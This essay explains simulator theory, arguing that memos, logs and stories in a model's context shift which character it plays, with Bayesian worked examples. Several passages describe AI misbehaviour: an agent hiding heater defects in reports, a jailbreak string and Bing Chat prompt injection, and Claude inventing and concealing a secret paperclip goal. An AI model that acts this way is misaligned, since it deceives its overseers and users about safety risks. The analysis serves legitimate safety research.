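# How Documents in Context Select the Character a Language Model Plays: The Simulator Account

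## What does it mean to say that a language model simulates characters?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. According to simulator theory, the model continues a text as a likely author of that text would, so everything written so far counts as evidence about who is writing, who is speaking and what those people want. The pseudonymous writer janus named the theory in a 2022 essay, *Simulators*, and researchers at MIT, DeepMind and Anthropic have since defended versions of it. Companies now use language models as agents, which read memos, logs and web pages during long tasks. If the theory is right, these documents can change the character whose actions the model is writing.

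### From predicting text to playing an assistant

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines this kind of model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context, all the text the model has before it, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. To write with the model, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay, and each token added becomes part of the context for the tokens after it.

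Developers obtain the distribution by training the network on a very large body of existing text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The average penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so when a text could continue in several ways, the network does best by spreading probability over all of them. A network trained only in this way is called a base model. It has no particular tendency to answer questions. If the context ends with a question, a base model may produce an answer, a second question, or the rest of a short story in which a character asks the question.

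*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a next-token predictor into an assistant. They format the context as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's turns. An early version, from 2021, put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Mathematicians call this conditioning, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases that fit an observation, here the context. Developers then post-train the model by running it on many such dialogues and adjusting its parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. The network still produces the next token of a transcript, although researchers disagree about how much of its behaviour that description covers after post-training.

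### Why prediction calls for a model of people

People with beliefs and purposes write most text, and facts about those people help to predict it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story that a Claude base model completed. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, and does not know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. In the completed story, David gives her a lukewarm reference. That ending is likely because of David's ambition and the habits of people who write such stories, not because of the rules of English.

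Training corpora don't label authors with their beliefs, so a network would have to infer those beliefs from the text alone. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed in a small experiment that this can happen. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

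The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but most of the network's own articles were consistent, because the sixth proposition in an article depends on who wrote the first five. Of the network's articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and the remaining 36% only an author who believed both sets. Andreas found that a linear classifier could recover the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, so its representation of the author influenced the text.

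The toy world contains three kinds of author and almost nothing else to learn, and real models represent authors less consistently. Andreas also prints a sample from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet remembers her always making it for them in childhood. No author with coherent beliefs would write that. The paper therefore claims only that real models *sometimes* form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the context, and of other agents it mentions, and that these representations then influence what the model writes.

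### The simulator and what it simulates

janus's essay began from a mismatch. Earlier theory about advanced AI had mostly concerned agents that pursue a fixed goal, and GPT-3 did not look like one. Given one prompt it would write a smuggler's plans, and given another it would argue the opposite side of any question. janus proposed to separate the rule from the things that the rule produces. The simulator is the model, seen as a rule for carrying a text forward. The people, programs and scenes in the text are *simulacra*, and those among them that speak or act are what other authors call personas or characters.

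A language model is like the laws of physics, and its characters are like the people those laws govern. Two students sitting an exam are governed by the same laws, yet one may answer a question wrong and the other right, so we attribute the wrong answer to the student rather than to the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer or a threat in a model's output belongs primarily to a character in a particular context, and a different context may bring out a different character.

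As janus acknowledges, the analogy is not exact, because knowledge of the course lies wholly in the student and not in the laws of physics, whereas a network's parameters do store facts. A more important difference for documents in context is that the complete state of a physical system determines what happens next, or at least the probabilities, while a couple of pages of text, in janus's terms, severely underdetermine their source. They leave most things about it open, from the writer's motives to the events that prompted the writing. The model's context is therefore partial evidence about a situation, and Bayes' rule describes how such evidence ought to be combined.

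The separation of rule and character led janus to the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. It builds on an older idea in AI safety, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If it is also possible in principle to predict what agents do, then a model whose objective is prediction can depict agents with any aims, and with any competence up to the limit of the model's own ability. The same model can write a brilliant conspirator, a bungling one and the detective who catches them both. Its objective doesn't favor any of them, and a villain's plan will fail if that is how such stories usually go. The thesis doesn't imply that all aims are equally probable, since their probabilities depend on the context.

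janus argues that even if a simulator aims to predict well, pre-training does not reward it for steering towards text that is easy to predict. During pre-training the network only assigns probabilities to tokens that already exist, so its predictions never affect the text it sees next. This is a good argument about base models, provided that training has produced a predictor and not something with a hidden objective. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model writes whole responses and the procedure rewards some of them. janus described working out what such methods do to a simulator as a very high priority.

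A language model doesn't commit to one character in advance, the way an actor studies a part. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a dialogue agent to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. Unlike a human player, the agent doesn't settle on an object at the start. Its answers only have to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each rules out some of the objects that were still possible. When the person gives up, the agent names an object that fits. If the person regenerates that last reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

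Characters work like the object in the game. At any moment, many characters are compatible with the text, each with some probability, and more text rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues add that an agent could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing down its object in a monologue hidden from the user. The agent would then be committed to an object, but that commitment would consist of text in its context.

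### Model, implied author, character

In another pair of samples in Andreas's paper, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is described as a physicist, Pat predicts that the two will fall at the same rate. When Pat is described as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text continues with a correction and an explanation of the error.

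Pat is a character who is wrong in the second sample. The correction comes from the implied author, who is the writer, real or fictional, that the text so far makes likely. Here that is somebody who knows physics and is explaining it. The model is the rule that gave a high probability first to Pat's mistake and then to the correction, and it is neither Pat nor the implied author.

An implied author can want things that the characters do not. The writer of Linda and David's story wants the plot to include a betrayal, while David wants a job. In a memo, the implied author and the character are nearly the same, because the writer speaks in their own voice. In the transcript of a chat or of an agent's work, the Assistant is a character, and the implied author is whoever would produce a transcript like this one, which is harder to picture. A document in such a transcript may be direct evidence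 about the Assistant, and it may also be evidence about the kind of text the Assistant is in.

### Later versions of the idea

janus has described the paper by Shanahan and colleagues as a second presentation of the framework in *Simulators*. It is the firmest of these works on the simulator's lack of aims, and denies that a base model has any "true authentic voice" beneath its roles. nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, turned to the Assistant in particular. Developers had specified this character very thinly, and in the discussion that followed *the void* nostalgebraist traced most of its noticeable qualities either to early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or to the models' attempts to fill in what nobody had specified.

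Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named this idea the "persona selection model", though they don't claim to have originated it. In their version, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is. The essay *preface to simulacra and simulators* argues that work on base models is still relevant to today's chatbots because most of a chatbot's knowledge of the world comes from predictive training, and because developers need a prompt to create an assistant character before they can reward it.

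### Predictors or simulators?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) rejects both "simulator" and "imitator" because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can write the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, by starting with the primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes. The model also has to predict experimental results that a scientist only had to record. Predicting which mistake a given person will make takes skill, even though the person makes it without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's errors without being prone to them herself. Because predicting human text is different from being a human, and harder, it would be surprising if networks learned to do it by thinking as humans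 do.

In a comment beneath the essay, Yudkowsky says its target is the belief that training on human text cannot produce abilities that humans lack. The argument works against that belief but is much weaker against janus's theory. As a reply in the same discussion explains, *Simulators* does not claim that a network predicts people by re-enacting them in detail. The simulation is the text itself as it grows, and the network supplies the rule that takes it from one token to the next. The theory need not specify how the network computes each step. The actress fits this reading rather well, since she too plays a character whose mistakes are not her own.

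Some critics would still drop the word. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* recommends reasoning directly about predictors and asking what the model would predict for the next token. This is safer, but it gives little guidance when the context is forty pages of an agent's working notes. A more usable rule is to ask what sort of process probably produced the text, and then what that process would write next. The rule fails on Yudkowsky's examples. The person who posted the primes already had them and the model does not, so the continuation will look like a pair of factors but be wrong. A speaker's manner and aims are usually easier to infer, often from a few sentences.

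## How does text in the context select a character?

Simulator theory treats this kind of inference as a calculation with probabilities. Let x stand for the context, y for a piece of text that could come next, and c for a character who could be speaking. The probability of y is then a weighted average over the possible characters:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) × p(c | x)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

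p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

The sign Σ_c means the sum of the expression that follows it over every character. In that expression, p(y | c, x) is the probability that character c, in this context, would continue with y. The weight p(c | x) is the posterior, the probability that c is speaking given everything in the context. It depends on the prior p(c), the probability of c before the text arrives, and the likelihood p(x | c), the probability that a text involving c would read like x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each character's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all characters.

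*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors in the sum "condition on the latent" and "infer latent", where a latent is something that shapes the text without appearing in it. Both factors depend on the context x. A note that the release has moved to Friday changes what any employee would write next, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about which sort of employee is writing. A reader learns more about that from a note in which the writer jokes about fooling the auditors. So a document can change an agent's behaviour without changing its character. Simulator theory makes distinctive predictions only about documents that shift p(c | x), the probability of each character given the context.

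When the context fits several characters, the model's prediction is an average over them, but the text it produces does not read like an average character. If the context leaves open whether the speaker is Dutch or English, the next word will be Dutch or English, not a blend of the two. That word then moves the posterior over speakers sharply towards one of them.

### Odds and a worked example

Two characters are easier to compare if we divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other:

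p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x) = [p(c₁) / p(c₂)] × [p(x | c₁) / p(x | c₂)]

For any two characters, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The denominator in Bayes' rule, which sums over all possible characters, cancels, so there is no need to list them. The text's absolute probability doesn't matter either. Any particular page of prose has a tiny probability under every character, and even a vivid page leaves the odds unchanged if both characters are equally likely to write it.

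The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a model. An AI agent at a company is writing a report on a product that has a defect, and the model could be playing either of two characters. A faithful employee has a prior probability of 0.98 and hides a defect with probability 0.01. A concealer of faults has a prior probability of 0.02 and hides a defect with probability 0.6. Before any further evidence, the probability that the report hides the defect is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 2%.

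Now suppose the context gains a passage that is five times as likely if the character is the concealer as if it is not, such as a line in the agent's earlier notes about keeping bad news from customers. The prior odds on the concealer were 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The passage raises them to 5 to 49, a probability of 5/54, or about 9%. Each further passage of the same strength multiplies the odds by five again, provided the passages are independent given the character.

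| Passages read | Odds, concealer to faithful | Probability of the concealer | Predicted concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5 to 49 | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 25 to 49 | 34% | 21% |
| 3 | 125 to 49 | 72% | 43% |

The passages are equally strong evidence, but the first adds about four percentage points to predicted concealment and the third about 22, because a small probability multiplied by five is still fairly small. So if an experimenter shows an agent one document and sees no change in its behaviour, the document may still have carried evidence. Predicted concealment can't go above 60%, however many passages are added, because even a character known to be a concealer owns up 40% of the time.

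A passage can reach a ratio of five without containing a shocking sentence. Its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so small differences compound. If each token in a 200-token passage is 1% more likely under the concealer, the ratio for the whole passage is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.

Such ratios can be computed for a real model, at least between characters that a prompt can name. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, from librarian to dragon. G. then subtracted each summary's log-probability under the plain Assistant from its log-probability under the persona's prompt. A larger difference means the text is stronger evidence against the Assistant. The difference was close to zero for the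 librarian and the professor, and large for the dragon and the pirate.

### What the character does is evidence too

The same rule applies to the model's own output. If the agent in the example hides the defect in its report, the probability of the concealer rises from 2% to 55%, because a concealer is 60 times likelier to do this (0.6/0.01). If the agent reports the defect openly, the probability falls only from 2% to 0.8%, because concealers also report defects fairly often. It would take five open reports to cancel out one hidden defect.

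When an exact Bayesian predictor conditions on its own outputs, the probability it gives the concealer stays at the prior of 0.02 on average across many runs, so the feedback doesn't eventually turn every agent into a concealer. The agent hides the defect with a probability of about 2.2%, which raises the concealer's probability to 0.55, and reports it with a probability of about 97.8%, which lowers the concealer's probability to 0.008. The weighted average, 0.022 × 0.55 + 0.978 × 0.008, is about 0.02. Individual runs still drift, some towards the concealer and most away from it. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A steady drift in one direction across many runs would need some other cause, such as new documents that favour one character, or a model that doesn't update exactly.

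### Why three copies do not count as three

The table multiplied by five three times because the passages were independent given the character. The general rule for three passages is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c)

where each passage counts only for what it adds to those before it. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are copies of x₁, because a program pasted the same memo into the context three times. After the first copy, the second is just as probable under the faithful employee as under the concealer, since the program would have pasted it either way. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and so is that of the third. The three copies together have a ratio of 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, and the concealer stays at 9% instead of rising to 72%.

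In most real cases, the documents partly overlap. Three memos by one manager share opinions and turns of phrase, so each adds less evidence than the one before. If their likelihood ratios were 5, 2 and 1.5, the combined ratio would be 15 and the probability of the concealer would rise to 23%. A working agent's context is full of quoted emails, repeated instructions and summaries of earlier text, so counting the documents or words in it will usually overstate the evidence.

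Repetition can still be good evidence of where a text came from when one source is more likely to repeat itself than another, even if the repeated words give no information about any character in the text. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a case in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a report on janus's experiments with GPT-3. The model often got stuck repeating a sentence. Its training data included discussions of an earlier model, GPT-2, that quoted samples with the same fault. So GPT-3 would sometimes end a loop by remarking that this was an example of text from a transformer language model, the transformer being the type of network that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are. In one of janus's samples, a text about a writing tool broke down into line after line of the word "and", and then the model wrote that the essay was about how to use GPT-2.

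### From the text to the author, and from the author to the character

So far the formula has gone directly from text to character. That works for a diary. It works less well for an agent's context, where other people wrote most of the documents and the character whose next action matters wrote few of them. Such documents bear on the character through an intermediate step. They are evidence about the setting, meaning the implied author, the genre and the situation, and the setting is evidence about what kind of character is likely to be in it. If s stands for a setting, the posterior for the character becomes an average as well:

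p(c | x) = Σ_s p(c | s, x) × p(s | x)

To extend the employee example with more invented numbers, suppose 98% of contexts like this one come from ordinary office records, where one employee in a hundred is a concealer, and 2% come from corporate thrillers, where half are. The concealer still has a prior of about 2%. If the context then adds a paragraph about rain on the windows and a cabinet locked for the first time in years, that paragraph doesn't mention the employee, but it is 20 times likelier in a thriller than in an office record. It therefore raises the probability of a thriller from 2% to 29%, which raises the probability of the concealer from 2% to 15% and predicted concealment from 2% to about 10%.

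janus noticed something of this kind in GPT-3. According to Alexander, janus found that characters in the model's stories were most likely to start wondering about the nature of their world after the model had made a mistake. One such mistake is a story set in the Victorian era in which a character takes out her cell phone. A historical novelist would almost never write that sentence. Somebody writing a dream sequence, or a story about a simulated world, well might. Such stories are much rarer than historical fiction, but the likelihood ratio is so large that it overwhelms the prior, and the continuation that follows is the one a writer of strange fiction would produce. The characters begin to discuss the inconsistencies around them and to ask whether they are dreaming.

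The phone changes what kind of story the woman is in, and people in that kind of story think about different things, even though the phone is not evidence about her temper or plans. The model produced the phone by an unlucky draw; nobody supplied it as a clue. Once it was in the context, it counted like any other text.

This is weak evidence for the theory. Alexander does not say how often it happened, and janus used a tool for choosing among many continuations, which favours remarkable ones. A model that had only learned that anachronisms tend to precede talk of dreams would write the same story. The theory's advantage is that a single rule covers this case, the GPT-2 loop and Andreas's encyclopedia.

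In other simulator accounts, the prompt selects a setting first. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a generative model as a prior over worlds. A prompt picks out the worlds that satisfy a condition, in proportion to their likelihood. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives a quasi-formal statement of simulator theory in which the hypotheses are whole text-generating processes, such as a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. They include processes that never occurred, such as a game between Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II. The prior over these processes comes from the training data, the architecture and the training algorithm, and a prompt updates it in what the essay calls a "roughly-bayesian" way.

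The same essay points out that every part of a prompt is evidence in this inference. A user may open by stating that everything below is true, hoping to establish the text as factual, but that statement is also part of x. It might even make fiction more likely, because honest records seldom open with such assurances and invented ones sometimes do. Similarly, a heading such as "internal memo, confidential" shifts the probabilities only as much as such headings actually distinguish memos from stories about memos.

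### Where the formula is exact

Researchers first applied the mixture formula to language models to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the examples select a "concept" the model has already learned, in this case the pattern in biographies of giving a nationality after a name.

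In Xie and colleagues' theory, a two-stage process produces every training document. The process first draws a concept from a prior, then generates the document with a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. Xie and colleagues assumed that the language model has learned the resulting distribution perfectly, so its output is the mixture, with concepts in place of characters.

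Their proof extends the odds calculation to an unlimited number of examples. After n examples, the likelihood ratio between a wrong concept and the right one is exp(n × rₙ), where rₙ is the average log ratio per example. If rₙ converges to a negative number, the ratio shrinks exponentially toward zero, leaving only the right concept. In the employee example, each passage multiplies the odds on the faithful employee by 1/5, so rₙ would be −log 5, about −1.6.

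A prompt made of separate examples doesn't look like any training document, because no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The joins between examples introduce errors. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins, which is easier when the examples are longer. An agent's context has the same problem, since it combines documents that no single author would have put together, and it has many more joins.

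*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition. It covers any process that first draws a source from a prior and then lets that source generate a sequence. A transformer trained to predict these sequences with the usual penalty of −log p does best by matching the true probability of each next token, as with ordinary text. Because the source is unknown, that probability is a mixture of the sources' predictions, weighted by the posterior. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, training on prediction alone therefore leads the network to this mixture, whatever the prior and the sources, without a separate instruction to reason about sources.

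Small transformers come very close to this ideal. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a network learned to predict flips of a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, a problem with the same structure as the two-employee example. Over 256 predictions, its total shortfall against the exact Bayesian predictor was 0.0017 bits, barely distinguishable from zero. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a network with 2.67 million parameters learned a one-to-one mapping between two sets of symbols from examples. Each new pair rules out some of the remaining mappings, and the network's uncertainty fell in the same steps as in the exact Bayesian calculation, with an average error of 0.003 bits. When an input appeared a second time, the network's uncertainty about the answer dropped to almost nothing, as it should, since the earlier example had already given the answer.

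These results concern outputs, whereas *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) examines the internal states of small transformers trained on loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains, with three possible sources for each. In the middle layers, the internal state was close to a weighted average of three vectors, one per source, and the weights in that average followed the exact posterior as the sequence grew longer. When Yan and colleagues replaced these weights with random ones, the networks' predictions moved most of the way to the mixture that the new weights implied. In these networks, p(c | x) therefore describes behaviour and is also an internal quantity that researchers can find and change.

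### What does not carry over to real models

Researchers can calculate the correct posterior for a coin with two possible biases and compare the network with it, but they can't do this for a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows the prior or has a list of the sources. Yan and colleagues also fitted weights for three personas in a pretrained Llama model, and the weights moved towards the right persona as its statements accumulated. They call this evidence qualitative because they had no exact posterior to compare the weights with. Baker and colleagues write that real-world transformers approximate the factorisation "at best loosely".

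The small experiments themselves give some reasons to doubt this account. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, a transformer trained on five concepts failed on prompts from concepts it had never met, and reordering the same four examples changed its accuracy by 10 to 40%. Yan and colleagues gave three main sources 90% of the training data and divided the rest among minor sources. As they increased the number of minor sources, leaving less data for each, the networks stopped picking from a stored set and began to estimate the source afresh from statistics of the context. There are very many human authors, and most have left little text. If the result extends to them, a large model probably assembles a character from the evidence more often than it retrieves one, and the sum over c should run over a continuous space of characters rather than a fixed list. The odds rule still holds after this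 change, but the idea of a fixed prior for "the concealer" becomes much vaguer.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found direct evidence that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They tested models for the martingale property, which an exact Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated draws from one source. The models violated it, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. Models could still update in the right direction by roughly the right amount. Most uses of simulator theory need only that, and researchers can check it by measuring how behaviour changes as evidence accumulates. But the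 violation does remove the guarantee that a model's own output won't push it steadily one way.

Post-training further weakens the derivation. The argument for the mixture depends on a penalty for poor prediction, but a model that has also learned from rewards has had a different objective, and no theorem makes its outputs a posterior average. We can still use the formula to describe such a model, treating the Assistant as a character to which post-training has given a very high prior, but the evidence that this description is good has to come from experiments. G. offers some evidence from asking Llama, under each persona, whether it had written a given text. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, the answers depended on how much more predictable the text was for that persona than for the Assistant, as they would in a likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant always as the alternative.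 G. presents the Bayesian reading as a hypothesis, since the evidence is correlational and G. did not identify the circuits that would carry out the test.

Of the terms in the formula, c has the least settled definition. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) remark that researchers often use the word "persona" while its meaning "stays vague". They define a persona as the set of characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes defining it as stable regions in a space of the network's internal activations. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), a persona is the text of a first-person backstory placed in the prompt. Under this last definition, the persona is part of x, so it doesn't have to be inferred.

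The choice matters because any probability distribution can satisfy the mixture formula in many ways, including a trivial one with a single c that stands for the whole model. Simulator theory has content only if the c's are recognisable characters whose aims stay fixed while the context changes. The definition by Minder and colleagues is the most useful here. It requires a persona to have consistent values but not to behave identically everywhere, since persona and situation together predict behaviour.

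Suppose an agent reads about a hiring freeze and then leaves a defect out of its report. The text may have made the model more likely to play a deceptive character, or the model may still be playing the same employee, with the same values, who is now afraid of losing their job. Both explanations fit the report, but they imply different behavior in situations unrelated to the freeze. A deceptive character should also falsify an expense claim or blame a colleague for a missed deadline, whereas a frightened but otherwise honest employee should not.

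## Why could a memo, a log or a story change what the agent aims at?

Simulator theory predicts that a document written by someone else can change an AI agent's aims as well as its beliefs. This is puzzling because most people who read about a hiring freeze still want the same things afterwards, even if they act differently.

A memo, a log or a story can change what the agent aims at because the agent is a character that a language model plays, and the text helps determine that character's aims. Training makes some aims much more probable than others, and the model infers the rest from the text. A person reading the same document would already have aims before starting. The model is more like someone reading a novel who comes to a letter kept in a character's desk and learns from it about both the events it describes and the person who kept it.

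An agent's instructions usually state a goal, such as writing an accurate report on returned products. The goal is good evidence about what the character wants, but it doesn't settle how much the character cares about the employer's reputation, or whether it would mention a problem that nobody asked about. A document can change the agent's aims by filling such gaps, without contradicting the instructions.

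On this account, a memo, log or story changes the model's estimate of who the character is, rather than changing the character's mind. The next action follows from the new estimate, as though the agent had been that sort of employee all along.

### Three documents and one report

Suppose an agent at a company that makes electric heaters has to summarise the month's returns, and some of the heaters overheated. The documents below are inventions. Each could change what the agent writes, by a different route. The first is a memo in a shared folder:

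> To all regional managers: Dana's team closed the March complaints before the auditors arrived, and none of them reached the file. Lunch is on me. Let's do it again in June.

The memo is evidence about the organisation, even though it was not sent to the agent and contains no request for it. A manager is celebrating hidden complaints to a long list of people without giving an excuse, so the manager evidently expects them to be pleased. The model can infer that clean records matter more than safe heaters in this workplace. People who do well there mostly share these priorities or go along with them, and the agent is a member of staff in this transcript. An employee who wants clean records would blame the overheating on customers or leave it out.

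A model given a job can also take on human traits that it associates with the job. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute this to the model drawing on the humans in its training data when it plays the Assistant. A model given a job at a dishonest company might similarly take on the motives of people who work there, although those motives would have to overcome much more of the Assistant's training.

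The same memo could also push the agent the other way. Memos like this one often reach the public through a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, so they may well appear in text written to condemn them. The implied author could then be a reporter or a prosecutor, and the employee who writes next could be the one who exposes the company. Simulator theory describes how a memo could change the agent's aim, but the direction of the change depends on what kinds of text contain such memos, which is an empirical question.

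The second document is a log:

> 09:14 Return 311, melted casing. Filed under cosmetic damage.
>
> 09:31 Return 312, scorched carpet. Filed under cosmetic damage.
>
> 09:47 Return 313, fused plug. Filed under cosmetic damage.

If these are the agent's own entries, the model can infer what sort of agent would write them without first working out what the company is like. The agent might want to hide a fire risk, it might be careless, or its form might have no better category. These explanations lead to different reports. An agent hiding the risk writes that there were no safety issues. A careless agent adds up its categories and reports the total. The agent whose form was too limited mentions the scorched carpet, because it can now write in sentences.

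A log can also influence a model without any inference about aims. A model that had only picked up the pattern would still file return 314 under cosmetic damage. Changing the task can distinguish the two explanations. If a customer asks whether it is safe to leave the heater on overnight, the filing pattern doesn't indicate how to reply, but a wish to hide the risk would favor a reassuring answer.

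Even a few words can serve as a log of what the Assistant has just done. Marks and colleagues discuss attacks in which a meaningless string of characters causes an assistant to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here's", which it would not normally do. They argue that the model then infers from these words that the Assistant is probably complying, and writes a compliant continuation.

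The last document is the beginning of a story:

> The last truck left before Christmas with the heaters on board. In the dark office, the program that wrote the safety reports opened the file again. In nine years nobody had asked it what it wanted.

The story contains no company policy and no record of misconduct, but its genre suggests what the program might want. An author who writes the story's last sentence has probably decided that the program wants something and is about to reveal what. In fiction, a lonely machine usually wants freedom, revenge, or to save the people its owners have put in danger, and each wish has a usual ending. If the agent is playing that program, it might hide a warning in the report's tables or refuse to write the report.

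A story can change what the agent aims at only if the model treats the agent's work as part of the story, or at least as the same kind of text. A story in a folder called "staff writing competition" is mainly evidence that somebody at the company writes stories. But this story is about a program that writes safety reports, and it appears in a context where a program is about to write one, which gives the model some reason to connect the two.

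### Learning, obeying and being persuaded

If the agent reads the memo and then leaves the overheating out of its report, character inference is only one possible reason. The agent may have learned that the March complaints were closed and concluded that they didn't belong in the summary. It may have taken "Let's do it again in June" as an instruction. Or a longer version of the memo might have argued that the complaints were fraudulent and convinced the agent.

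Attackers can plant instructions in web pages for chatbots to follow. *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) links to a demonstration in which hidden text on a website made Microsoft's chatbot try to extract personal information from the user. This attack can work simply because the chatbot follows instructions without distinguishing whose they are.

Persuasion is harder to separate from character inference, because it can also change what an agent values. But an argument persuades by giving reasons, so a good rebuttal should undo its effect. The heater memo contains no reasons. Even if someone proved to the agent that hiding complaints is bad policy, the memo would still be evidence that people at this company hide them.

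| Effect of the memo | What changes | What should undo it | Where else it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | A belief about the complaints | A correction | Where the complaints matter |
| Obeying | The task | A contrary order from someone with authority | Within the scope of the instruction |
| Being persuaded | A judgement | A good rebuttal | Wherever the same reasons apply |
| Inferring the character | The estimate of who the agent is | Evidence that the memo came from an unrelated company | In whatever else such an employee would do |

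The last column shows whether the change spreads to unrelated tasks, which is the test from the hiring-freeze example. The test isn't decisive, because an agent persuaded that only fools follow rules would also misbehave on many different tasks. The effects can also combine, as when a model infers a character who takes orders from people like the memo's writer and then obeys such an order.

### A secret goal for Claude

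Marks and colleagues report a case in which a model made up a goal because the text it was continuing required one. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that it could keep the goal hidden by discussing only general differences between AIs, and gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer that never mentioned paperclips.

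The machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Their explanation is that the model knows the Assistant is an AI and picks a plausible secret goal from the AIs it has read about. They add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a hidden goal Claude had acquired on its own matched the most famous example in the literature. If the same opening words appeared in a bank clerk's diary, the model should guess a secret that fits a clerk, such as embezzlement or perhaps writing a novel.

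The researchers' text had already established, though, that there was a secret goal and that the speaker was hiding it, so the model only had to name the goal. A simple association between AI, secret goals and paperclips would be enough for that. It explains the next few sentences less well, because there the goal shapes a plan for the conversation. The implied author may also be joking, since plenty of people would finish that sentence with "paperclips" as a joke. And ordinary office documents seldom assert that their reader has a secret goal, so this case is a poor guide to how often a memo would lead a model to invent one.

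### When the plot changes and the character does not

The paperclip goal belongs to the Assistant, but Marks and colleagues also consider how things could go wrong when the Assistant's own aims are good. The model may be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is one of the characters, and that story may turn out badly. They mention *Breaking Bad*, in which a chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord, and *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a soldier is an assassin without knowing it. At the start of *Breaking Bad*, the teacher has no plan to become a criminal, though the writers may already have one for him.

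An implied author may want the hero to fall, but Marks and colleagues also describe a version with no implied author, in which events follow the usual course for that kind of text. They call this "narrative agency", but are unsure whether it is really agency. It has no human-like psychology to analyse, but it comes from the training data, so researchers may be able to study it with many of the tools they use on characters.

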